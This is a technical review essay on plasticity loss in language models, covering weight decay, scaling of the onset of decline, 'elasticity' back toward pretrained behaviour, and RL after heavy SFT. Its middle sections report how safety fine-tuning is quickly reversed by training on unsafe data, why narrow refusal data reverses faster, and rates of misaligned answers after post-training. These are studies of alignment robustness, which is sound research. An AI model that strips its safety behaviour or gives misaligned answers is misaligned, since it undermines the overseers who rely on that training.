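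They also found that a weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of one set of matrices in the attention layers (the parts of a language model that move information between words), and that the models with lower rank learned better. This fits poorly with the usual accounts of plasticity loss. In the image classifiers, falling rank went along with worse learning. The rank measured in the language models is a property of the weights, while the rank measured in the classifiers is a property of the activity the weights produce, but the contrast supports Wang and colleagues' warning against judging plasticity by rank alone.

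How well a pretrained model learns later therefore depends partly on its training recipe. Two models with the same design, data and amount of pretraining can differ in plasticity because of weight decay alone, so we can't say in general that long pretraining makes networks rigid without accounting for the recipe. The study gives less guidance about very long pretraining. The best weight decay fell from 1.0 to 0.3 between 20 and 140 tokens per weight, but this was tested on only one model design, and OLMo-1B was trained on about 3,000 tokens per weight. Han and colleagues suggest that in heavily overtrained or very large models, a lower pretraining loss may matter more than extra plasticity.

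They also didn't measure how much the models forgot, and their fine-tuning was all supervised. A model pretrained with high weight decay might learn more from RL, but it might also lose more of its pretrained abilities, as the linear network did.

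## Do larger language models keep their ability to learn?

The decline in OLMo-1B did not appear in OLMo models with 7 billion weights, but those models may not have trained for long enough. Testing this would require training models of many sizes in the same way until each one starts to get worse.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), of the San Francisco AI company Zyphra, ran that experiment for *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia also worked on the image classifiers and the simulated ant, and is not the Hernandez who studied the move from text to Python.) Earlier work had found that wider networks lose less plasticity, but it tested them on problems such as scrambled digits.

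### Eight languages in rotation and a ninth as the test

The researchers built eight models with the same design, ranging from 5 million to 314 million weights. These counts exclude the table that encodes the vocabulary, which is the same length in every model and makes up nine-tenths of the smallest model.

Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then on 5 billion each of written Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then started again with English. Each block is a task, and eight tasks make a cycle of 40 billion tokens. The longest runs lasted 48 cycles, or 1.9 trillion tokens.

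At the end of each cycle, the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and discarded it, so Vietnamese was new to the model every time. None of the other eight languages is in the same family as Vietnamese, which should limit how much the model can carry over from them.

The score for this test, or probe, is the area under the validation-loss curve, which is smaller when the loss falls sooner or further. The researchers measured the copy's loss on unseen Vietnamese text every 95 steps, about 100 times in all. Suppose they had taken only four readings, and one copy's losses were 4.0, 3.0, 2.6 and 2.4 while another's were 4.0, 3.4, 2.6 and 2.4. Both end at the same loss, but the first averages 3.0 and the second 3.1, so the second has an area about 3% larger.

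The area also depends on how good the copy is at Vietnamese when it starts. A model that starts out better because of the other languages it has learned gets a smaller area even if it then learns no faster. So a model's plasticity could be falling from the beginning while growing transfer from the other languages hides it. The area could also grow without any loss of plasticity, since a model that becomes more specialised in its eight languages might start out worse at Vietnamese and still improve as quickly as before.

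### How much worse, and when

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues report each area as a percentage change from the same model's first probe. A score of +1 means the area is 1% larger than it was after the first cycle, so we can't tell from the score whether the model is worse than a fresh one.

Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, but the larger ones started declining later. The models with 5 and 12 million weights began to decline right after the first cycle, the 83-million model after the seventh, and the 106-million model after the eighth. The larger models also improved more before they declined. At its best, the 53-million model had reduced its area by 0.5%, and the 314-million model by more than 1.5%.

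These are small changes. Changing which language came just before the probe moved the area by about 2%, with English the most helpful and Japanese among the least. Model size had a larger effect, with an increase from 12 to 27 million weights cutting the area by 6%. At that rate, a 1% increase in the area is equivalent to making the model about an eighth smaller. The curves show models that learn slightly less well than they did at their best, a milder result than Zyphra describes in *Plasticity Loss in Continual Learning*, its plain-language account of the work, which says that simply continuing to train a model on new data is "doomed to grind to a halt".

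Abrupt switches between tasks caused much of the harm in the image classifiers, and the language rotation has many of them. The researchers therefore also trained their three smallest models on all eight languages mixed together, as in ordinary pretraining, and probed them every 5 billion tokens. All three still got worse eventually, so abrupt switching can't be the whole explanation.

With mixed languages, the 27-million-parameter model fell back to its first score after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages were rotated. Mixing may have slowed the decline, but the first scores aren't comparable. The first probe came after 5 billion tokens of mixed text but after 40 billion tokens of rotation, when the model had presumably learned more that was useful for Vietnamese. A model takes longer to fall back to a worse starting score. For this model, 475 billion tokens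 is also about 17,000 per parameter, nearly six times as many as OLMo-1B had.

Repeated text may have contributed to the late decline in the rotation. Each language had 100 billion training tokens, so any model that went past the 20th cycle must have trained on some text twice. But all the models started to decline before that point.

### A formula for the onset

To find when each model started to decline, the researchers looked for the lowest point on its curve. With one probe per cycle, several models had their lowest point at the same probe, so the researchers added probes after Chinese and German, which help with Vietnamese about as much as Russian does. They then averaged each run of three consecutive probes to reduce noise and used the lowest point of the smoothed curve.

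The best fit to the eight onsets was

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269

where *T* is the onset in tasks and *P* is the number of weights outside the vocabulary table. Ten times as many weights delay the onset by a factor of about 6.7. Because that is less than ten, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues call the growth sublinear and conclude that size brings diminishing returns.

| Weights (millions) | Measured onset (tasks) | Onset from the formula (tasks) | Measured onset (tokens per weight) |
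|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 6,100 |
| 12 | 6 | 9 | 2,500 |
| 27 | 16 | 19 | 2,900 |
| 39 | 18 | 25 | 2,300 |
| 53 | 54 | 32 | 5,000 |
| 83 | 54 | 46 | 3,200 |
| 106 | 62 | 56 | 2,900 |
| 314 | 118 | 138 | 1,900 |

Plasticity loss clearly starts later in larger models, but the shape of the trend is much less certain. The measured onset triples between 39 and 53 million weights and is the same at 83 million. The two smallest models both have an onset at task 6, which may be the earliest value the method can return, because the first three probes come after tasks 2, 6 and 8 and their average is assigned to the middle one. If the smallest model declined sooner than that, the true curve is steeper.

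The exponent has a standard error of 0.10 and a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 1.08. The interval includes an exponent of 1, which would mean that onset grows in proportion to model size. A straight line fits the eight points almost as well as the power law, explaining 89.1% of the variation against 89.7%. The researchers prefer the power law because, when they left out one model at a time and predicted its onset from the rest, the power law's typical error was 18 tasks, against 31 for the line.

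Most of the straight line's error comes from the largest model, which has 314 million parameters. Refitted to the seven smaller models, the straight line predicts an onset at about task 197 for the largest model, and the power law predicts about task 159. The measured onset was task 118. This supports diminishing returns, but it comes from a single training run, and even the power law predicted too late an onset.

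### From 314 million weights to a trillion

A task is 5 billion tokens, so the formula gives an onset of 65,000 × *P*^0.8269 tokens, or 65,000 × *P*^−0.173 tokens per weight. For a model with 1 billion weights, the onset is 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For a model with 7 billion weights, it is about 9 trillion tokens.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues make both of these extrapolations and compare them with the OLMo results. They say that the smaller OLMo model began to get worse at 2 trillion tokens, and that the test of the 7-billion-weight model also ran to 2 trillion. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* gives about 2.5 trillion and 3 trillion instead. With the corrected figures, the extrapolations still agree with the results, but less closely. The agreement is stronger evidence for the smaller model, because any formula that puts the onset for 7 billion weights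 beyond 3 trillion tokens would fit the larger model's result equally well.

The paper's extrapolations stop there. The last three rows of the next table extend the formula further and are not Zyphra's results. They are far outside the fitted range: a trillion weights is more than 3,000 times the size of the largest model in the experiment.

| Weights | Onset from the formula (tokens) | Onset (tokens per weight) | Pretraining, for comparison (tokens) |
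|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 | 3 trillion (OLMo-1B) |
| 8 billion | 10 trillion | 1,250 | 15 trillion (Llama 3 8B) |
| 405 billion | 260 trillion | 640 | about 16 trillion (Llama 3 405B) |
| 1 trillion | 540 trillion | 540 | 20 trillion (at 20 per weight) |

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a training schedule of 1.2 million steps for the 405-billion-parameter model, with batches that grow to 16 million tokens. This adds up to about 16 trillion tokens, or 40 per weight.

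On these numbers, Llama 3 8B was trained past its onset and the two larger models stopped far short of theirs. The claim about the 8B model is fragile, because moving the exponent by one standard error shifts its onset to as low as 6 or as high as 17 trillion tokens. The straight-line fit gives 14 trillion. The claim about a trillion weights is much more robust. Even if the exponent is lowered by two standard errors, the onset comes at about 70 tokens per weight, more than three times the 20 that the usual recipe provides. Under the fitted formula, the onset doesn't fall to 20 tokens per weight until a model has about 2 × 10²⁰ weights.

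All of this assumes that one power law holds across the whole range, which eight small models can't establish. The experiment also didn't include models that use only some of their weights for each token, as many of the largest models do. Zyphra expects that in extremely large models plasticity loss may take "a surprisingly long time" to appear, and notes that it generally begins after more tokens than are recommended for efficient pretraining.

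Developers are most likely to go past the onset with small models, because these are cheap to run and keep improving with more pretraining. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* cites evidence that pretraining loss keeps falling up to 10,000 tokens per weight, which is several times the onset for a model with a billion weights.

Reinforcement learning adds training on top of the pretraining total in the table. A model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of pretraining would need about 520 trillion more tokens, 26 times as many, to reach the onset. By Cursor's figure, 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went into later training, which is less than six times the compute of pretraining. Compute isn't the same as tokens, and the experiment can't show whether RL tokens reduce a network's ability to learn as fast as a change of language does. Still, this formula gives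 little reason to expect the largest models to become rigid enough to preserve what they learned in pretraining.

### What a model can do after its onset

The onset is, by definition, the point at which a model learns Vietnamese best. The 27-million-parameter model reached its onset at task 16, after 80 billion tokens, but until 320 billion tokens it still learned Vietnamese faster than it had after the first cycle. If Llama 3 8B behaves like that model, it would still learn close to its best at one and a half times its onset token count.

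The probe also stops after 5 billion tokens. A copy with a larger area might just be learning more slowly and catch up after a few billion more tokens, unlike the small models that ossified on Python.

### Learning rates, weight decay and the comparison with OLMo

The smaller models also trained at higher learning rates, so some of their early decline may come from taking large steps for a very long time. For the smallest and largest models, the researchers chose the rates that gave the lowest loss after 5 billion tokens of English, which were 0.003 and 0.001, and they interpolated for the sizes between. They tuned the rates only on English but used them for the whole rotation.

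Every model used the usual weight decay of 0.1, but the shrinkage at each step is the weight decay multiplied by the learning rate. Without a gradient to maintain it, a weight halves in about 2,300 steps in the smallest model and 6,900 in the largest, while a task lasts about 9,500 steps. Step length and shrinkage therefore both changed along with model size. Training several sizes at one learning rate would show how much of the trend is due to size.

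Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay might delay the onset, citing Han and colleagues' finding that values above 0.1 improve later fine-tuning. However, in *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026), a summary of their work, Han, Bordt and colleagues list as open questions how the benefit scales to much larger models and whether it appears in models trained with a lot of RL.

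The researchers also reset the optimiser and repeated the learning-rate warmup at the start of every task. This prevents the oversized steps that Adam can take after a sudden switch, a known cause of such declines, so the decline probably lies in the weights themselves.

Zyphra kept the learning rate constant after each warm-up, whereas Meta lowered it a hundredfold for Llama 3 405B, from 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁷. Rofin and colleagues attribute OLMo-1B's decline mainly to its falling learning rate. If they are right, OLMo's schedule determined when the decline came, and its closeness to Zyphra's 1.8 trillion is a coincidence. Zyphra's models got worse without any decay in the learning rate, so their decline needs a different explanation.

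The two studies may have measured different kinds of damage. The OLMo-1B results included a good deal of forgetting, whereas the Vietnamese probe doesn't test the other eight languages.

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that decay hurts later training. The researchers pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights, using either a decaying learning rate or one held constant after warm-up. The constant-rate models did better after SFT, including when they were overtrained, even where decay gave better results straight after pretraining. Like Rofin and colleagues, the researchers link the harm from decay to sharpness.

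Ordinary models trained with learning-rate decay would not necessarily start losing plasticity earlier than Zyphra's did. If sharper models also learn new features more readily, as Rofin and colleagues think, a decayed model might score better on the Vietnamese probe and worse on everything it knew before. Zyphra could settle this by decaying the learning rate in copies of its models before the probe.

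### Quiet units and attention that spreads or collapses

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for internal properties of the models that changed as learning got worse. They tracked three in detail for the models with 12, 53 and 106 million weights, and none followed the decline reliably.

Weights generally grew with more training, as they had in the image classifiers. But in the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank steadily between the eighth and twentieth cycles, while the model was losing plasticity. The 53-million-parameter model got better at learning Vietnamese over its first seven cycles, while its weights were growing.

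Dormant units, here those at or below 1% of their layer's average activity, became more common in the two larger models and were concentrated in the second-to-last layer. More than 95% of that layer's units were dormant in the 53-million model, and nearly 80% in the 106-million model. The 12-million model lost the most plasticity of the three, yet its share of dormant units did not rise after the fifth cycle.

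The remaining measurement concerns attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. Each head spreads a total weight of 1 over those tokens. If *p* is the weight on each token, the entropy −Σ *p* log *p* measures how widely the head spreads them. It is 0.69 for an even split between two tokens and 6.2 for an even split among 500. The researchers averaged each head's entropy over many positions in Russian text. They called a head collapsed if its average was below 10% of the maximum possible, about the entropy of the two-token split, and lazy if it was above 90%, slightly more than the entropy of the 500-token split.

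Collapsed and lazy heads both appeared, but in no consistent pattern. The share of collapsed heads rose in the 53-million model and fell in the 106-million model. Lazy heads became more common before the onset in the 106-million model but after it in the 12-million model. Sometimes a whole layer changed. The first layer of the 12-million model collapsed more and more during training, while the last layer of the 53-million model collapsed for several cycles and then recovered.

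The researchers say they found no "smoking gun", and that their measurements are correlations that don't explain why any of these changes happen. The result fits Lyle and colleagues' conclusion that plasticity loss has several independent causes.

Like the dead units in the image classifiers, the dormant layers are poor evidence that old mechanisms survive, because long training may have shut down earlier structure in the 53-million model. However, the researchers measured dormancy on Vietnamese text, which the model had never trained on. A unit that responds to Russian endings or Chinese characters could look dormant on that text but still work in its own language. Repeating the measurement on the eight training languages would show which units had stopped working.

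## Fine-tuned models that drift back towards their pretraining

A model can learn a new behaviour quickly and lose it just as quickly. If it then falls back on its behaviour from pretraining, pretrained structure could outlast later training even in a network that has kept all its plasticity. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this happens, and call the tendency elasticity. It has two parts:

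- **Resistance.** A model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves on to a later one.
- **Rebound.** The further fine-tuning has taken a model from its pretrained behaviour, the faster the model goes back when someone trains it in the opposite direction.

Under the paper's formal definition, a model is elastic if a simple procedure, using far less data than the original fine-tuning, brings it back to within a fixed distance of its state before fine-tuning.

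### Forwards and backwards

To test whether models resist fine-tuning, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models with 7, 8 and 13 billion weights on general instructions, truthful answers, or safe replies to harmful requests. They saved a copy after each third of the data. For each pair of copies, they then trained the later one on answers written by the earlier one (backwards) and the earlier one on answers written by the later one (forwards). The forward loss was higher in all 27 comparisons, by 0.1% to 42%.

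I'm not sure how much of this is resistance. The two directions use different texts as targets, and a model's loss on a text can't fall below the text's randomness. If answers become more varied as fine-tuning goes on, the forward loss will be higher even without resistance. Copy 1 had also already been through a third of the fine-tuning, so the test only compares fine-tuned states with each other, not with the pretrained model.

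To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. A second experiment used safe and then unsafe replies. The copies with the most positive training started with the best scores, but their scores fell fastest and ended up below the others. The fall then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behaviour again and starting to resist further change.

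The pattern held on film reviews when the negative data came first, and when the second stage used DPO (a method that trains a model to favour one answer over another). But the second stage always taught the opposite behaviour directly, so the scores would have fallen in any network that could still learn. Oddly, more training made them fall faster.

### Stronger in larger models

Ji and colleagues repeated the rebound test on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. The larger the model, the faster its score fell at first and the more slowly it fell afterwards. A 72-billion-weight Qwen model also showed the effect. They then tested copies of TinyLlama saved at six points between 0.1 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and rebound grew with the amount of pretraining.

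These results conflict with the idea that scale removes the influence of pretraining. They are compatible with Zyphra's finding that larger models keep their ability to learn for longer, since a model that learns quickly can also learn a reversal quickly. But three sizes from one family are weak evidence for a trend, and Ji and colleagues leave open how elasticity grows with model size.

The TinyLlama result has another possible explanation. In the OLMo-1B work, weight changes of the same size did more damage after longer pretraining. TinyLlama has about 1.1 billion weights, so its final checkpoint had seen roughly 2,700 tokens per weight, about where OLMo-1B began to get worse. It might therefore lose any recently learned behaviour quickly, without a specific tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour.

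### Why this is not plasticity loss

The elastic models learned to write positive reviews from at most 10,000 examples, then learned to write negative ones from at most 2,000. A network that had lost its plasticity would have been slow at both. These models change readily, but the change doesn't last, whereas the Atari agent that cycled through five games had nearly stopped changing its weights.

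If a few hundred examples can bring back an old behaviour, the network probably kept most of what produces it. Elasticity therefore supports the conclusion of the survival argument without relying on its first premise, but only for fine-tuning that is small and easy to reverse.

### The compression argument

Ji and colleagues explain elasticity through data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a token the model gives probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits to store. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict a dataset is therefore the same as training it to store that dataset in as few bits as possible.

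They then treat a model's training history as the joint compression of three datasets: the pretraining corpus *D*₁, the fine-tuning set *D*₂, and some later data *D*₃. They represent each dataset as a tree of continuations, with a probability on every branch. A finite model captures the tree only down to a certain depth, and the probabilities in the combined tree are averages weighted by dataset size.

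Let *k* be the size of the pretraining data *D*₁ divided by the size of the fine-tuning data *D*₂. By the theorem, when *k* is large and *D*₃ is much smaller than *D*₂, adding to *D*₃ changes the model's fit to the fine-tuning data about *k* times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining and 10 billion of fine-tuning, *k* is 1,000. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

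The proof assumes that the datasets are independent and that the branch probabilities in each follow the same Pareto distribution, with many small values and a few very large ones. Ji and colleagues say the choice of distribution is the main limitation of their theory. I think the assumption that the model compresses the datasets jointly is a bigger problem, because developers train on them one after another.

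Suppose harmful requests make up the same share of both datasets, and are followed by a refusal 10% of the time in the pretraining text and always in the fine-tuning data. If the pretraining dataset is *k* = 1,000 times larger, a model that weighted its data by volume would refuse only 10.1% of the time, so fine-tuning would hardly have taught it to refuse. Fine-tuning works in practice because recent training affects the model far more than its volume alone would predict, and the same should be true of any later training.

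The theorem also doesn't predict rebound. In the proof, the fit to the fine-tuning data changes in proportion to 1/*k* for each unit of |*D*₃|/|*D*₂|. As a rate per token of new data, this is a constant divided by |*D*₁|, because |*D*₂| cancels. So the amount of earlier fine-tuning should not affect how fast the model reverts, and more pretraining should slow it down. The results of both experiments were the opposite.

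(There is a problem with the signs as well. The paper subtracts the compression rate from a constant to get a "normalised" rate, so a higher value means better compression, and the theorem has both normalised rates rising as *D*₃ grows. Taken literally, new data would improve the fit to both of the older datasets.)

The remaining claim is about relative speed, that later data disturbs a small dataset's influence much more than a large one's. The experiments don't test this because they measured only the fine-tuned behaviour, not how much the fit to pretraining text changed.

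### An explanation that leaves pretraining out

Some later work has adopted the elasticity account unchanged. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), for instance, describes deeper alignment as a larger deviation from the stable pretrained configuration, which creates a stronger restoring force. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) explains the same reversals differently.

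They start from the way SFT works. Each update moves the model's score for a token in proportion to the target probability minus the model's current probability. Huang and colleagues call the effect of the second part the rebound force, because it always pushes against whatever the model currently does. In the simplest version of their formula, for a single token, it equals

−*A* × Σ *a*² + (1 − *A*) × Σ *b*²

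where *A* is the probability of an aligned answer (one that behaves as intended, such as a refusal), the *a*s are the probabilities of each token given an aligned answer, and the *b*s are the same for other answers. A sum of squares is 1 if the answers always use the same token and 0.1 if they spread evenly over ten.

If *A* = 0.9 and every refusal opens with the same word, while the other answers are spread evenly over ten opening words, the force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If the refusals are also spread evenly over ten opening words, the force is only −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. The formula therefore predicts that narrow fine-tuning data will make a behaviour easier to reverse. It doesn't include the size of the pretraining corpus, and when *A* is low the force points the other way, towards alignment.

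Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Models trained to be safe quickly became unsafe when trained on unsafe data, however long their safety training had lasted. Models trained on misaligned answers recovered just as readily, within a few training steps on harmless data. When the team taught refusals in four ways, from one fixed sentence to answers rewritten in ten styles, the models with narrower data lost their safety faster. The team describes these results only as consistent with the theory, because nobody can measure the forces directly in models this large.

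One of their tests comes closer than Ji and colleagues' to showing spontaneous drift. After safety training, they fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions unrelated to safety, and the models still became less safe. But they had also fine-tuned every model on Alpaca before the experiment began, so the models may have been returning to that earlier stage and not to pretraining.

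The return was also incomplete. Huang and colleagues took models whose behaviour had gone back to its starting level and measured the probability they assigned to the data from the first stage. For Gemma 2B on safe replies, the typical probability per token was 25% in the base model, 32% in a reversed model that had first received 128 steps of safety training, and 35% in one that had received 1,024 steps. The more first-stage data the reversed models had seen, the faster they relearned the first behaviour. A pull towards pretraining can't account for these remaining effects. Traces of earlier training seem to survive later training, whether the earlier training was pretraining or fine-tuning.

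Their theory covers SFT on limited data, and they say its validity at industrial scale is unclear.

### When the later data is no longer small

The compression argument predicts a return to pretrained behaviour only when *k* is large. As RL grows towards the size of pretraining, *k* approaches 1 and the pretraining corpus loses its advantage. Once RL is the larger of the two, the argument predicts that a disturbed model will fall back on what it learned in RL. Elasticity is therefore not a reason to expect pretrained behaviour to outlast heavy RL. Cursor's compute figure for Composer 2.5 would put *k* at about 0.18.

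But a run that uses a lot of compute doesn't necessarily use a lot of data, and the theory offers no rule for measuring the size of an RL run. Suppose a model makes a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, and a test suite marks each one pass or fail. The attempts total 10 billion tokens, but the model wrote them all itself, so the run adds at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, of information from outside the model. RL could rival pretraining if size is measured in tokens, but it might always stay tiny if size is measured in outside information. Ji and colleagues' DPO experiment doesn't help choose between these measures, since it used prepared answers and a small dataset.

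### What ordinary post-training leaves behind

Developers don't normally train a model in one direction and then the other. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested pretraining's influence after ordinary post-training by varying the pretraining text and keeping post-training the same. After post-training, a model whose corpus included extra text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34% for a model pretrained on the unaltered corpus.

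The text a model is pretrained on can still affect its behaviour after post-training, though not always in the way one would expect. Extra text about *misaligned* AI also left the post-trained model less misaligned than the baselines, so an auditor who had read only the corpus would have predicted the wrong result. Post-training may more easily correct a behaviour that the model already represents clearly.

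Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured retention more broadly, comparing nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after a stage of training, on about 100 sets of questions. They counted the individual questions that a model got right before and wrong after, because gains on other questions can offset these losses in the average score. If a model gains 7% of the questions and loses 12%, its score drops by only 5 points.

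They also subtract the losses that guessing would produce. If a model scores 80% on questions with four options and guesses evenly whenever it doesn't know, about 6.7% of its answers were lucky guesses. If it scores 75% afterwards, we should expect 6.7% × 25%, or 1.7% of all questions, to flip from right to wrong by chance. Subtracting these leaves about 10.3% as forgetting.

Research on continual learning, which trains models on one task after another, mostly reports heavy forgetting. Harmon and colleagues found far less in the pipelines that developers use. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, which was worse on questions about culture and general knowledge, and larger models generally forgot less. Training base models to reason, by SFT or RL, caused about as much forgetting as instruction tuning and improved mathematics and logic more.

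"Low to moderate" is a generous label, since Harmon and colleagues count anything up to 20% as moderate. But some of the measured loss isn't lost knowledge. One mathematics model did badly largely because it ignored the prompt, sometimes producing random text in several languages, and some coding models gave a number where the test required a letter. The researchers say that a newly wrong answer may mean only that the model no longer produces something it still knows.

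The study provides evidence of retention in models that were still learning, which fits elasticity better than rigidity. However, it tests only the models' answers, so it doesn't identify the mechanism. Its results are also least clear for the category that would include heavy RL, models given large amounts of reasoning training after instruction tuning. Forgetting in these models ranged from minimal to high, and no single factor explained the differences. Harmon and colleagues group SFT and RL together in this category, and their one RL example, Intellect-2, showed almost no forgetting and almost no improvement, probably because training had barely changed it.

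## Reinforcement learning after too much supervised fine-tuning

Developers usually give a base model some SFT before RL, so that it answers in the right format and already solves a few problems. But *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that too much SFT can leave a model that RL struggles to improve.

### Two epochs or thirty-two

The experiment used EvoLM-4B, a model with 4 billion weights whose pretraining corpus excluded the test questions. The researchers fine-tuned it on 100,000 mathematics examples and saved copies after 2 and 32 epochs (passes through the data). Both copies then received the same RL with GRPO, a relative of PPO. GRPO has the model try each problem several times (eight here), then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

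| | After 2 epochs | After 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Token entropy | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| MATH-500 score before RL | 15.2% | 15.8% |
| MATH-500 score after RL | 25.7% | 22.0% |

A loss of 0.002 means the model gives a typical token of its training examples a probability of 99.8%, so it has practically memorised them. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. If every token were a choice between two options, an entropy of 0.184 would correspond to a split of about 95.5% to 4.5%, and 0.024 to a split of about 99.6% to 0.4%.

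Test scores before RL favored the 32-epoch copy, which was slightly ahead of the 2-epoch copy on MATH-500 and on the average of all the benchmarks. But RL raised its average by only 4.9 points, against 7.9 for the 2-epoch copy, and it finished behind. There was one early sign of this before RL. With several tries at each MATH-500 problem, the 32-epoch copy solved 27.0% and the 2-epoch copy 30.5%.

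The 32-epoch training was deliberately extreme, with a constant learning rate and no weight decay, and the paper reports no error bars. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests on which almost all the scores are below chance. On GPQA, for example, guessing among the four options would score about 25%, but no copy got above 15%. Much of the improvement on these tests may have come from giving answers in a form that the grader accepts. The mathematics results are easier to trust, and they show the same trend.

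### Learning only from sampled answers

SFT gives a model the right answer even if the model had assigned it almost no probability, whereas RL can only reinforce answers the model produces itself.

Take a problem with two possible answers, A with probability *p* and B with probability 1 − *p*. Let *z* be the model's score for A minus its score for B, so that *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*). If the answers earn rewards *r_A* and *r_B*, the expected reward is

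*J* = *p r_A* + (1 − *p*) *r_B*.

Since *p* changes with *z* at the rate *p*(1 − *p*), the expected update to *z* is proportional to

d*J*/d*z* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*r_A* − *r_B*).

Suppose B is right and A is wrong. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09 at *p* = 0.9 and about 0.001 at *p* = 0.999, which is 90 times smaller. The model also tries B only once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in ten. With eight attempts at a problem, the chance of seeing B at least once falls from 57% to 0.8%. If all eight attempts give A, they all earn the same reward, so none is above or below average and the model learns nothing from the problem under GRPO.

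Progress is very slow at first and speeds up as B becomes more likely. If training could adjust *z* directly by plain gradient ascent, lowering A's probability to 50% would take about 76 times as long from 99.9% as from 90%.

SFT on answer B does not have this problem, because its gradient with respect to *z* has size *p*, which is close to its maximum when the model is confidently wrong. So the same network can change very little under RL and very quickly under SFT. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) provides some support. It fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion weights for 20 epochs on each of three tasks in turn, covering mathematics, code and general questions, and later tasks became only mildly harder to fit. The model and data differ from EvoLM-4B's, so a better test would be to give the 32-epoch copy SFT on something new and see whether it learns as fast as the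 2-epoch copy.

Shen (2025) proves a more general version of the result in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*. If training could adjust a model's scores freely, the expected RL gradient would never be larger than twice the entropy of the model's responses. A model with almost no entropy left would therefore have an expected gradient close to zero, even if its answers were bad.

### Larger gradients, smaller movement

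The gradients that Liu and colleagues measured appear to contradict this. During RL, the 32-epoch copy had much larger gradients than the 2-epoch copy, yet its weights moved less and its rewards improved less.

The formula describes the average gradient on a model's scores, while the researchers measured the gradient on its weights. The weight gradient is the score gradient multiplied by how strongly the scores respond to the weights. Liu and colleagues describe the over-trained copy as sitting in a sharp region of the error surface. For two-way splits like those above, the 32-epoch copy's *p*(1 − *p*) would be about 12 times smaller, but its weight gradients could still be larger if its scores were more than 12 times as sensitive to the weights.

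The gradients are probably also erratic. GRPO divides each attempt's advantage over the group average by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. If one attempt in eight gets a different reward from the rest, its weight in the update is about 2.5, compared with 0.9 for each attempt in an even split. A confident model usually gets the same reward on every attempt at a problem, so it learns nothing from most problems and occasionally gets a large update from a single rare attempt.

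Large gradients that keep changing direction don't move the weights far. Both RL runs used AdamW, a version of Adam, so a gradient of +1 at every step moves a weight by about one learning rate per step, while a gradient that alternates between +10 and −10 leaves it close to where it started. The researchers also scaled down any gradient with a norm above 1, so larger gradients produced little extra movement. This explanation fits the measurements, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it. They could do so by measuring how closely gradients from different batches align, much as Wang and colleagues' "optimization readiness" does.

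RL moved the weights much less than SFT had, and it left in place the few weights that SFT had pushed far from their pretrained values. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that RL can't move a model out of the region where too much SFT has left it. That conclusion is too strong, because RL used a third of the learning rate and its reward didn't specifically favor reversing those changes. But if the over-trained copy was rigid, its rigidity mostly preserved the changes SFT had made.

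### Halfway back to the base model

Liu and colleagues repair an over-trained copy before RL in two steps, which together take about three minutes on one graphics chip:

1. They average each weight with its value in the base model, usually in equal parts.
2. They look for the tokens on which the over-trained copy's entropy differs most from the base model's, and estimate how much each neuron raises the score of the chosen token. The 1% of neurons that raise it most, for any of these tokens, go back to their values in the base model.

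| Starting point for RL | Mathematics after RL | All benchmarks after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs of SFT | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs | 17.5 | 14.9 |
| 32 epochs, averaged with the base model | 19.3 | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs, averaged, then neurons reset | 19.7 | 17.5 |

The repaired model had the lowest average score at the start of RL (5.4), because the repair had undone part of the SFT, but the highest at the end. Liu and colleagues point to its gain of 12.1 points, but a model that starts low has more room to gain, so the final scores make a fairer comparison. Averaging the weights produced most of the improvement, and the neuron reset added half a point. Keeping 60% of the SFT weights gave better mathematics scores than keeping 40%, but worse results elsewhere.

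The repair also raised the 2-epoch copy's score on the non-mathematical tests after RL, from 14.1 to 16.3, but its mathematics score fell from 20.0 to 18.9. So even two epochs may have reduced its ability to learn, unless the mathematics score is the more reliable measure.

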